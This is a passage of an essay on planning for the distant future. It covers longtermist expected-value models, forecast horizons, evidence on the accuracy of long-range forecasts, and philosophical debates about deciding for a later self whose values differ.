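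Nobody knows the value of r. Tarsney is fairly confident that it is below 1% a year. The most pessimistic academic estimate he knows of, from the astronomer Martin Rees, gives humanity an even chance of surviving the century, which implies about 0.7% a year. At the low end, Tarsney sees no clear reason to rule out rates too small to matter over 100 trillion years. He thinks 0.000135 is toward the high end of the plausible range, which would favour the research if people do settle the stars.

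The thresholds also depend heavily on the other inputs. If $1 million raises the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and a future Earth supports 100 times as much welfare as today's, the steady-state threshold rises 500,000-fold, from 0.000000012 to 0.006. Tarsney calculates his own value of p by dividing an assumed one percentage point by hours of work, not from evidence that pandemic research prevents extinction. He also sets aside the possibility that the research does harm, which could make p negative. Someone who is clueless about the distant effects of her acts may be unsure whether p is even positive, and a low r would not resolve that doubt.

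### Tiny probabilities of vast payoffs

Uncertainty about r strengthens the case for the research, because the lowest rates contribute so much to the average. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is no more than one in a million. The chance of both is one in a million, and in that case the research is worth at least 47 million times as much as the health programs. The expected value of the research is therefore at least 47 times that of the programs, even if the research is worthless in every other case.

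More speculative possibilities have a larger effect. Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of the paper adds a one-in-a-million chance that each star could support 10²⁵ lives, mostly as simulated minds running on enormous computers. The research is then worth over a hundred billion times as much as the health programs. An anonymous reviewer told Tarsney that the chance of such a future might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make its contribution negligible. Tarsney thought this was overconfident, but it is hard to see what evidence could settle the matter.

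Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives the objection if people should always maximize expected value, but that on some plausible views of the facts, almost all of the research's advantage depends on outcomes with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Many philosophers doubt that anyone should give up a nearly certain benefit, such as saving 333 lives, for a chance that small, and they call the willingness to do so fanaticism. On more optimistic estimates, someone would have to ignore probabilities as high as 10⁻⁸ to prefer the health programs. Tarsney doesn't claim to know which probabilities are small enough to ignore.

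He also raises a doubt that the models leave out. A civilization might last for millions of years while its institutions and moral norms swing between good and bad, so that the expected value of its survival is close to zero. He thinks such an exact balance would be an improbable coincidence. But the expected value could be a tenth or a hundredth of his figure without any such coincidence, and that would lower the thresholds for r.

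### Competition over long periods

Tarsney asks how much good a person can do for the distant future, and the economist Robin Hanson asks what will limit that person. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson divides every decision into what people want and what they must accommodate, and argues that the second matters more over longer periods.

Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours has to avoid falling off a cliff, but she doesn't need to work, eat or even drink. She can make art all day and betray her friends. If she cares about the next decade, she needs an income and people who trust her, and she has to compete with others for both. Similarly, a country can borrow heavily and close its schools to fight a two-year pandemic, but if it wants to prosper for a century, it has to consider its debt, birth rate and institutions, and how they compare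 with its rivals'.

Small disadvantages also build up. A firm with slightly higher costs than its competitors will probably survive the year but may not survive for decades. If two groups start with equal resources and one falls behind by 1% a year, it will have about 90% as much as the other after 10 years, 37% after a century and less than 1% after five centuries.

Hanson predicts that people's descendants will think much further ahead than people do now. The post doesn't explain in detail how this will happen, but the example of the firm suggests a mechanism. Groups that neglect slow disadvantages shrink relative to groups that correct them, so attention to the long run spreads. But a group benefits from this attention only if it also survives the short run. A firm that puts all its money into a thirty-year project may go bankrupt in the third year and lose its customers to a less patient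 rival.

Hanson complains that most people who claim to take a long view argue about what they want and assume that someone can bring competition under control. He thinks they should instead ask which groups will compete, which to join, and how to win.

A reader's comment on the post draws the opposite conclusion. If competition is strong, everything will end in much the same equilibrium whatever anyone does today. People can influence the outcome only if competition is weak, so they should plan for that case. In Tarsney's terms, strong competition makes r high. Even if there is a 90% chance of strong competition, the best act would be the one that does the most good in the remaining 10% of cases.

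The logic is sound if strong competition leads to the same outcome from every starting point. But it might have several outcomes, and early choices could decide which group wins. Choices made now may also affect how strong competition becomes. Another reader credits the United Nations Security Council with suppressing wars of conquest since 1945, which has allowed weak states to survive. This suggests that agreements can restrain competition for decades, though eighty years is short compared with the periods Hanson has in mind.

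### When a short lookahead is enough

Someone with a distant goal can sometimes choose her next step correctly without looking far ahead, as the kalah program did. Operations researchers call a planning horizon a *forecast horizon* if nothing that happens after it could change the best first decision.

*How long is long enough?* (Prat, Lusby and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to energy storage. An operator buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. She plans several days ahead and replans every 24 hours. To test whether she is planning far enough ahead, she solves the problem twice, first requiring the store to be as empty as possible at the end of the planning period, then as full as possible. If both solutions leave the same amount in the store after 24 hours, prices beyond the planning period cannot affect what she should do today.

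They tried this with four simulated stores and Danish electricity prices from the autumn of 2024. For stores that took roughly 10 hours to fill or empty, the shortest sufficient horizon was often more than 48 hours, a common choice in practice. For stores that took about five times as long, it was always well above 48 hours, and the longest for any store was 410 hours. A slow store that lost 1% of its energy every hour needed a shorter horizon than one that lost none. Like Tarsney's r, the leak reduces the later effect of today's choices, and after a week only about 18% of the energy would be left.

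Some problems have no forecast horizon, even with perfect forecasts. Suppose a partly full energy store can be emptied or filled in one period, but gives back only 80% of the energy put into it. Today's price is 100, and all the later prices the operator can foresee lie between 80 and 100. If the store has to end empty, she should sell today, when the price is highest. If it has to end full, she should sell nothing, because buying the energy back would cost more than she earned. Seeing another month of similar prices wouldn't help her decide.

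Some career decisions may have a forecast horizon, and others may not. If a student would need the same chemistry course to become a doctor or a pharmacist, she can enroll without predicting which career she will prefer.

In other cases, a short lookahead sometimes gives the wrong answer but does little harm. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (2016), Jiang, Singh and Tewari identified several features of decision problems that limit the loss from a short lookahead. Unlike researchers who study model error, they assumed that the planner's model is accurate. Some of the features concern only the rewards, some only how actions lead from one state to another, and some both.

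Lefebvre and Durand restate a limit that uses two of them. One is κ, the largest difference in value between any two states for an agent who acts as well as possible from each, calculated with the planner's own discount factor γ. The other is d, which measures how much the choice of action can change what happens next. It is 0 if actions make no difference to the next state and 1 if two actions can lead to entirely different states. Let γ_B be the discount factor above which more patience no longer changes the best policy. Then

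loss ≤ d·κ·(γ_B − γ) / [(1 − γ_B)·(1 − γ_B·(1 − d))]

If d is 0, the limit is 0. This is true of a website that recommends films if today's recommendation doesn't affect how well tomorrow's will do. The limit is also 0 if κ is 0, because every state is then equally good to be in.

The limit does not fall much until actions have very little influence. With κ = 1, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 9 when d = 1, 8.3 when d = 0.1, 4.5 when d = 0.01, and 0.8 when d = 0.001. An influence of 1% on each step can add up over 100 steps. The actual loss may be much smaller than the limit.

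### Irreversible first steps

Planning only a short way ahead does the most damage when an early step has large, irreversible effects. Suppose a village owns a forest that yields 1 unit of income a year. If the villagers clear it, they can grow crops worth 2 units a year for five years, after which the soil is exhausted and the land yields nothing. They know all this, and they make a new plan every year.

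Suppose planners look five years ahead. Over that period, clearing a forest now brings 10 units and keeping it brings 5. Waiting a year and then clearing it brings 9, because only four harvests fall within the five years. So they clear it now and get 10 units over a century, when keeping it would have brought 100. Their model was accurate and they replanned every year, but replanning couldn't help after the first year because the forest was already gone.

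If the villagers had planned one year further ahead, they would have kept the forest. Over six years, the best plan is to keep it for one year and then clear it, for a total of 11. But they would make the same plan again each year, so they would never clear it.

The loss depends on how long the forest stays barren. If it grew back after 15 years, the villagers would clear it five times in a century and earn 50 units. If it grew back after five years, they would clear it ten times and earn 100, the same as they would earn by leaving it alone.

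This suggests looking further ahead before taking steps that can't be undone, and replanning as needed for other steps. Keeping the forest also leaves the villagers free to clear it later if crops become more valuable. But waiting can be irreversible too. A woman who puts off medical school may find at 45 that no school will admit her.

### Persistence and predictability

Supporters of short planning horizons disagree with longtermists mainly about how long the effects of present choices last and how well anyone can predict them.

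Planning far ahead is most useful for choices whose effects are important, lasting and fairly easy to foresee, such as whether to let a species die out. The effects of getting up early may last as long as humanity does, but a longer horizon doesn't help someone who has no idea what they will be. Tarsney mentions the opposite kind of case, in which someone who buries an object that doesn't corrode can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years, but it will do nobody any good.

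Geoffrey Irving's limit of about a century could lead to great losses if some choices made now have foreseeable effects that last for 10,000 years. Evidence about forecasting can only partly settle whether such choices exist. Researchers have checked forecasts made years and decades ahead against what happened, but Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts made more than a century ahead.

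## How accurate forecasts are after 5, 10 and 25 years

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate past long-range forecasts had been, and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them. He did this for the foundation Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more when making grants.

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, but it gave no standard of reliability. Others are precise, but the facts needed to check them are hard to find. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. When researchers checked it, their two sources gave substantially different figures, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

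Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose forecasts come true half the time was about right if she gave each a 50% chance, but far too confident if she gave each 90%. Forecasters often had little reason to try hard, since nobody had arranged to check the results. Unless researchers can compare the forecasts with those from a simple method, such as continuing the existing trend, they can't easily tell a skilled forecaster from one who chose easy questions. Very few studies could show why some forecasters did better than others. Muehlhauser also doubted how much a foundation could learn from other people's forecasts, which often concerned different subjects and used different methods.

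In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and about 45% were rated accurate. The widespread use of computers in business was among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation for months or years was among the worst. Muehlhauser (2016) examined this case in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

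Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, which would make them hugely overconfident. As support, he cites their second list, of "less likely" innovations, on which they offered even bets "give or take a factor of five". Those odds imply chances between about 17% and 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have given each innovation on the first list a chance of more than 83%.

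The 45% doesn't show whether they were good forecasters, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations. A list that includes human hibernation is also harder to get right than a list of likely innovations.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting political forecasts in the 1980s. He avoided most of these problems by asking forecasters for numerical probabilities of events he had defined in advance. Most of the questions covered the next one to five years. When he published the results in 2005, he had almost none for longer periods, so they don't prove that experts can't forecast further ahead, although people sometimes cite them as proof. A few questions covered periods of 10 and 25 years, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

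Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored these forecasts. They chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Someone might be able to say 25 years ahead which countries are most likely to build a nuclear bomb, but nobody can name the American president that far ahead.

Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988, and 34 did so in 1997. In both years, they estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a verifiable test within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, they also judged 40 possible border changes, such as a secession from Sudan or a new border between Russia and Ukraine. Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 were specialists on nuclear weapons. Of the 34 in 1997, 11 were specialists on nuclear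 weapons and nine were specialists on borders. The others in both years were highly educated generalists.

Three of the countries became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea after its first test in 2006. Forecasters judged Pakistan and North Korea in both years, so the three countries account for five changes in 42 questions, or 12%. Nine of the 40 borders (23%) changed.

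Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is (f − x)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

Lower scores are better, and 0.25 is a very poor score for rare events. A person who gave every change a probability of 0 would have scored 0.12 on nuclear weapons over 25 years. A harder benchmark uses the frequency of change that actually occurred as the probability for every country, though nobody could have known that frequency in advance. The table compares the forecasters with this benchmark.

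| Subject and distance | Share that changed | Benchmark | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

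The nuclear specialists did much better than the benchmark at 10 and 25 years. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that became nuclear powers and 9% to the others. Generalists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists also raised fewer false alarms. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

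The specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes. Over 25 years, they gave an average chance of 37% to the changes that happened, slightly less than the generalists' 41%, and both groups gave an average of 14% to the changes that didn't happen.

All the scores got worse (higher) over longer periods, partly because more events happen in 25 years than in 5. This effect was about the same for nuclear weapons and borders, since the benchmark's score rose by 0.08 on both. But on nuclear weapons the specialists' score rose by only 0.03 and the generalists' by 0.05, while on borders both groups' scores rose by 0.09. The researchers estimated that errors grew 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. After 25 years, the border forecasters were only a little more accurate than someone who knew how many borders would change but not which ones.

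Tetlock and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls more slowly on subjects where specialists have an advantage from the start. This may be right, but they compared only two subjects, which also differ in other ways. They note, for example, that the engineering needed for a bomb follows from well-understood science, while nobody has an equally good theory of why borders move.

The study has serious weaknesses, most of which the researchers list. The long-range questions were a sideline in a larger project. The samples were small, and the forecasters identified themselves as specialists. They spent only about an hour on all the nuclear questions. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points and had to round anything below 5% down to 0. As a result, 65% of all the forecasts were 0. The researchers had also picked subjects they thought forecasters might do well on, in what they call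 a placid period of history.

The nuclear result also depends on just three countries. The statistical comparison used 126 pairs of scores, but these came from 42 questions at three distances each, and a country that tests a bomb in year 4 counts as a change at all three. The scores are therefore weaker evidence of specialists' skill than 126 independent results would be. To check how much the result reflected accidents of history, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also acquired the bomb, and the specialists' advantage grew slightly.

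### How yearly risks add up

A forecaster who is right about the risk in one year can still be wrong about the risk in a century. If an event has a probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of getting through 100 years without it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore 63.4%. Tarsney's rate r, the yearly chance that something cancels an act's lasting effect, compounds the same way.

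One common error is to add up the yearly risks, so that a 1% risk each year becomes 100% over a century. The error is small over short periods, since ten years at 1% add up to 10% and the correct figure is 9.6%. The opposite error is to average the yearly risks, which leaves the risk for the century at 1%. People can easily make this error if they think of a country as simply "dangerous" or "safe" and give much the same answer for any period.

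Tetlock and colleagues used each person's five-year forecast to calculate what their 10- and 25-year forecasts should have been if the risk stayed constant. A 20% chance in five years implies 36% in 10 years and 67% in 25. The forecasters' answers differed from the calculated ones by 8 percentage points on average. Simply adding up the risks of each five-year period matched their answers slightly less well. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised their later forecasts too little for a constant risk. The nuclear specialists' answers were closest to the calculated ones.

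The coarse scale makes this test less reliable. A forecaster who put the risk over five years at 4% had to answer 0%, and the formula then gives 0% for every longer period. But five periods at 4% make an 18% risk over 25 years, so a forecaster who answered 0% for five years and 20% for 25 years may have been consistent.

The 34 forecasters of 1997 also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists gave an average of 11% for the next 25 years and 40% for the next 100. Generalists gave 18% and 42%. If the risk were constant, 11% in 25 years would become 37% in a century, close to the specialists' 40%. The generalists' 18% would become 55%, well above their 42%. This is only a rough check, because averages don't compound exactly as individual forecasts do.

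### The existential-risk tournament

Well-informed people can also disagree about the distant future without either side persuading the other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2022 tournament in which two groups forecast threats to humanity over short and long periods. One group were specialists in these threats, and the other were "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record on short-range questions. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run danger from artificial intelligence.

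The organizers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments, but after four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much. Karger and colleagues think people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the next few years. Another possible explanation is that both sides had already heard most of the arguments.

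By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on these short-run questions, so the results don't show which side to trust. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

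The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly or events that rarely happen. The rules would do badly when a trend breaks. The participants underestimated some kinds of progress and overestimated others. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that standard by 2025. Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

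Participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their views about the risks by 2100, so we can't use the best scorers' views to tell whether the optimists or the pessimists are right about this century. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030.

### Other forecasts, by people and machines

In some collections of forecasts, the longer-range ones are about as accurate as the shorter-range ones. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, found this in forecasts that Open Philanthropy's staff had made about their own grants, such as whether a charity would hire staff in two more countries by a certain date. The 743 forecasts with a known outcome had an average Brier score of 0.217. About half of the events happened, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

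Prieto suggests that staff avoided long-range forecasts about things that looked hard to predict. A student can make a similar choice by planning far ahead only in the parts of her life that seem stable. But only 13% of the staff's forecasts were for four or more years ahead, and staff usually scored their own forecasts.

Economists have longer records because governments publish the same statistics year after year. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2026) tested simple statistical models on such series and found some of them reasonably well calibrated at both 10 and 25 years. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the ranges to which it assigns a 90% chance contain the true value about 90% of the time.

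A calibrated forecast may still not be very informative. One model that did well, the random walk, takes today's value as the best guess for every future date. Its range of likely values widens with the square root of time, so the range for 25 years is five times as wide as the range for one year. That range can help someone decide how much to save against bad luck, but she can't use it to predict whether the economy will be in a boom or a slump when she is 50.

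No comparable evidence exists yet for AI forecasts over decades. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on the same questions. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the accuracy of several systems is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Good Judgment, a forecasting company with an interest in the answer, disputes this. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* puts superforecasters ahead overall and points out that most of the questions settled so far looked only a short way ahead. The longer-range questions have not yet been settled.

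### From 25 years to 100

The nuclear forecasts are good evidence that people can foresee some political events 25 years ahead. Some people could tell which countries were most likely to build a bomb, taking about a minute per country. The border forecasts show how quickly this kind of skill can fade on another subject. Nobody has tested enough subjects to say which result is more typical, so a planner can't assume that her question is like the nuclear one.

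Tetlock and colleagues suggest that skeptics and optimists choose future questions together. Each side would nominate hard questions for the other and say in advance what result would change its mind. That would help with the choice of subjects, but it would still take 25 years to find out whether the forecasts were right.

There are no results for 100-year forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended them. On these curves, the border forecasters stop doing better than a constant answer of 50% soon after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists still do better than that after 100. But each curve uses only three time horizons, and always answering 50% is a weak benchmark for rare events, as the table shows.

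The forecasts about nuclear war will come due in 2047 and 2097. The specialists have the better scores so far because they gave a lower chance of war and none occurred. One nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists a score of 0.85 and the generalists 0.73 (lower scores are better). The two groups gave almost the same answer for the full century, so knowing which was more accurate early on doesn't help anyone choose between them.

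We also learn little about the yearly risk of a disaster from 25 years without one. If the risk is 1% a year, there is a 78% chance of seeing no disaster in that time. If it is 0.1% a year, the chance is 98%. So 25 quiet years are only slight evidence for the lower rate over the higher one. But over a century, the chance of at least one disaster is 63% at the higher rate and about 10% at the lower. Even a risk of 5% a year would leave a 28% chance of 25 quiet years.

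The formula also assumes the risk stays the same, which is harder to believe over 100 years than over 25. New dangers appear, and old questions stop making sense. Nobody in 1897 could have forecast which countries would have nuclear weapons in 1997, because nobody yet knew such weapons were possible.

Planning also requires forecasts of how each option would change the outcome, which these studies did not score. Tetlock's forecasters had to say whether North Korea would build a bomb, but a government needs to know how much a treaty or a threat would change the chance of that. It can observe only the result of the policy it adopts. Likewise, the 25-year-old choosing between medicine and music can find out only how the career she chooses goes. Even with good forecasts of both careers, she would not know which she will prefer at 45.

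## Deciding for a later self who will want something else

A woman of 25 may know that at 45 she will want security more than music, and still not know which preference to act on now. The economist Robert Strotz studied a simpler conflict, in which a person likes the same things at every age but gives extra weight to whatever comes soonest.

### Constant discounting

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who is free to revise a plan will keep to it if nothing unexpected happens. The answer depends on why she values some dates more than others. Strotz might look forward to champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday, and that reason stays the same as the date approaches. But if how much she values a date depends on how far away it is, that value changes every day.

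Let λ(d) be the weight a person gives to a benefit d years away. In 1956, someone dividing her savings between 1957 and 1958 compares λ(1) with λ(2). In 1957 she compares λ(0) with λ(1). She will confirm her original plan only if the ratio is the same both times. The same argument applies to every later pair of years, so

λ(1)/λ(0) = λ(2)/λ(1) = λ(3)/λ(2) = …

If we call this ratio γ and set λ(0) = 1, then λ(d) = γᵈ, which is exponential discounting. A person who discounts in any other way cannot count on keeping to her plans.

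Suppose a woman has 110 to spend over three years, gives the years weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and each year gets a benefit equal to the logarithm of what she spends. Her best plan is to spend in proportion to the weights: 60, then 30, then 20. A year later she has 50 left, but the two remaining years now have weights of 1 and 1/2. She therefore spends about 33 and leaves about 17 for the last year, although she has learned nothing new.

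Strotz thought a person who foresees this has two options. She can *precommit*, by making it impossible to change course or attaching a penalty to doing so. Strotz had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he earned less interest that way. Or she can plan consistently, which means choosing the best of the plans she will actually follow. He thought people would precommit more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities. Others had already noticed people paying to restrain themselves. The economist Alfred Marshall observed that poor people bought coal and alcohol in small amounts when a larger stock would have been cheaper. But *"Eyes Open" Self Control* credits Strotz as the first theorist to trace the need for commitment to the way people discount.

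His proof assumes that the value a person places on spending on a given date doesn't depend on when they judge it. If that value changes, a constant discount rate won't keep their plans consistent. A woman who discounts at a constant 1% a year will still abandon music at 45 if she no longer cares about it.

Strotz also trusted people to decide for themselves about any period that wasn't close. He thought a person could sensibly choose now how much to save and spend for the rest of her life, starting in a couple of years. Trusting her choice makes sense if her judgement fails only when a temptation is near, but it doesn't help if she will calmly hold different values in twenty years.

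### The young Russian

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he wants her to think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

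A person who receives a promise can ordinarily release the one who made it. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat. The troops should retreat. There are exceptions when something clouds a person's judgement, as when a smoker asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, but nothing clouds the middle-aged Russian's judgement.

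His wife may still believe that he can't release her, because she made her promise to the young man she married. Parfit finds this understandable. On his view, a person's identity over time consists in physical and psychological continuity, with no further fact behind it. Psychological connections, such as memories and character traits, can weaken over the years. When they are weak enough, it can make sense to speak of an earlier and a later self.

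Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this reasoning undermines the young man's plan. If the landowner is a different self, the young man has given away somebody else's inheritance, and Parfit finds it plausible that a promise can bind only the self who makes it. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed after twenty years, and may be no more bound by her promise than her husband is by his ideals. If his change of heart counts as a death, she may be his widow, and so no longer the wife whose consent the document requires.

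Parfit could answer part of this by pointing out that the wife made the promise, and that a legal document transfers the land to the peasants. But the complaint about the inheritance is harder to answer, because the more the young man thinks of the landowner as someone else, the less obvious it is that he may give away the landowner's property. And even if the wife should keep her promise, we still don't know whether the young man had good reason to ask for it.

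### Acting on present aims

On the *present-aim theory*, the young Russian has good reason to sign, because what a person has most reason to do depends on what he wants now. In the theory's simplest version, a person should do whatever best fulfils his present desires. The young Russian wants the peasants to have the land more than he wants to be rich at 50, so he should sign.

On the present-aim theory, a person's present aims can include aims for his future, so following the theory differs from living for the moment. Parfit imagines someone in agony who can either endure one more minute and then be free of pain for ever, or press a button that stops the pain at once but brings it back within a few minutes for another fifty years. If he cared only about his present experience, he would press the button. But as long as he now wants to avoid fifty years of agony, on the present-aim theory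 he shouldn't press it.

The main argument for the theory starts from a passage in Sidgwick. An egoist asks why he should give up his own happiness for the greater happiness of another person. Sidgwick saw that one could also ask the egoist why he should give up a present pleasure for a greater one in the future. Parfit develops this into an objection to prudence, the view that each person should do what is best for her over her whole life. Under prudence, she may favour herself over other people but not the present over other times, and Parfit asks why her reasoning can give special status to one but not the other.

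An obvious weakness of the simplest version of the theory is that it gives a young woman no reason to save for life after 60 if she doesn't care now about what happens to her then. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives a milder example. If Erik pays an extra £50 this month, his pension scheme will send him to a theme park when he is 90. He would love the trip now but probably won't at 90, so it would be foolish to pay for it just because he likes roller coasters now.

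Parfit prefers to the simplest version a "critical" one, on which some desires are irrational and others may be required. He allows that everyone may be required to care equally about all the parts of her own life, as long as this need not be her strongest concern. Erik would then keep his £50, and the Russian could still give away his land. But this version relies on an account of which desires are rational, and people who disagree about the Russian will probably disagree about that too.

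### Giving every age an equal say

Prudence is most convincing when pain or pleasure is at stake. Ostapiuk (2019), in *Human Now versus Human over Time*, quotes the economist William Stanley Jevons, who thought future pleasures and pains should affect us as strongly as present ones, with an allowance for uncertainty. An operation at 65 will hurt as much as the same operation at 25. A defender of prudence can extend this to desires, arguing that someone who will have a reason at 45 to want security already has a reason at 25 to provide for it.

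Parfit replies by asking about desires a person *used* to have. Suppose that for fifty years a man most wants Venice to be saved and to be one of the people who save it. He pays regularly into a fund for the city. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring about Venice. He has only a few years left, so if he counts his past desires equally with his present and future ones, and gives more weight to strong desires that lasted a long time, he may have to keep paying even though he doesn't want to and never will again.

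Few people would accept that. But if the defender of prudence says we may ignore past desires because they are past, she admits that the timing of a desire matters. She then needs another reason to treat present and future desires alike.

She could say instead that the man changed his mind about Venice, and that nobody has to serve values he has rejected. That reply causes trouble when applied to future values. In an example Parfit takes from Thomas Nagel, a young man values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. The prudential view requires him to give his predicted values the same weight as his present ones, apart from an allowance for uncertainty, so he might have to avoid signing political petitions that could embarrass him in middle age. Parfit thinks it is irrational, and perhaps impossible, to give equal weight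 to what one believes justified and what one believes contemptible.

The appeal to changed minds doesn't even apply to every past desire. From age 7 to 24, Parfit wanted to be a poet more than anything else. He later lost this desire without coming to think less of poetry.

Even if people grow wiser with age, a 25-year-old has no special reason to defer to her later values. Parfit argues that if she can already see that a particular later view will be better justified, she has in effect adopted it. She may also doubt that her present values are better than her later ones, but she can equally doubt that they are better than other people's. That doubt gives her a reason to consider the views of everyone who is as likely to be right as she is, not just her own at 45.

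I find this argument much stronger against some changes than others.

If the woman expects to prefer quiet evenings at 45, she can plan for that as she would for moving to a colder country. But planning for a later self who thinks art is a waste of time, if she expects to become one, means working against her current belief that art is worthwhile.

### Time-slices and plans

In *Reasons without Persons* (2015), Brian Hedden goes further than Parfit. On his view, called time-slice rationality, what is rational for someone at a given moment depends only on her state of mind at that moment. She should treat her beliefs about what she will want later the same way she treats her beliefs about what other people want. She may care about her later self's wishes, as she may care about a friend's, but rationality doesn't require her present preferences to match her past or future ones.

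This view has the advantage that we can decide what is rational without first settling puzzles about personal identity. The wife doesn't need to know whether the landowner is "really" the man she married. But a series of rational choices can be plainly wasteful. A student might pay 1,000 to transfer from medicine to music, and a year later pay another 1,000 to transfer back. Each payment suits her preferences at the time, but she ends up back in medicine and 2,000 poorer.

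Hedden compares such cases to conflicts between people in which everyone acts rationally and they all end up worse off. When the conflict is between one person's earlier and later selves, the same person bears both losses, and many readers will feel that the comparison leaves this out. Hedden disputes that it matters to rationality.

Michael Bratman and Edward McClennen think it can be rational to stand by a plan. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argues that people have too little time to reconsider everything constantly, and that they need settled intentions to coordinate with others and with themselves. A medical student who reconsidered every morning whether to become a doctor would make little progress in her studies. McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends "resolute" choice, in which someone adopts a plan and carries it out even though she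 would by then prefer something else if she had not made the plan.

Strotz, for example, gave up interest on his salary to protect himself from overspending. A resolute person could take the nine payments, put a quarter of each aside for the summer, and keep the interest. She would be better off throughout the year than someone who needs the protection.

The objection is that the benefit of making a plan may already be past when the time comes to act. If she has considered everything she cares about and now prefers to spend the money, why should an earlier decision stop her? Bratman later gave a partial answer, that it can be rational to resist a temptation if, after the plan ended, she would regret giving in and be glad to have held out. This applies to the student who wants to quit during a bad winter, but not to the Russian, who would never regret keeping his land once his ideals were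 gone.

### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew proposes that a person should decide by combining the values of her past, present and future selves. His rule takes a weighted average of the utilities those selves assign to each outcome, then uses her present beliefs to find the option with the highest expected utility. In a later blog post, he describes treating himself as a "corporate entity" made up of selves with different values.

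Suppose a 25-year-old woman values option A at 10 and option B at 4, but at both 45 and 65 she will value A at 2 and B at 6. Adding up the weighted values ranks the options the same way as averaging them, as long as she uses the same weights for both options.

| Assumption | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 14 | 16 |
| Double weight for the self at 25 | 24 | 20 |
| Double weight for the self at 45 | 16 | 22 |
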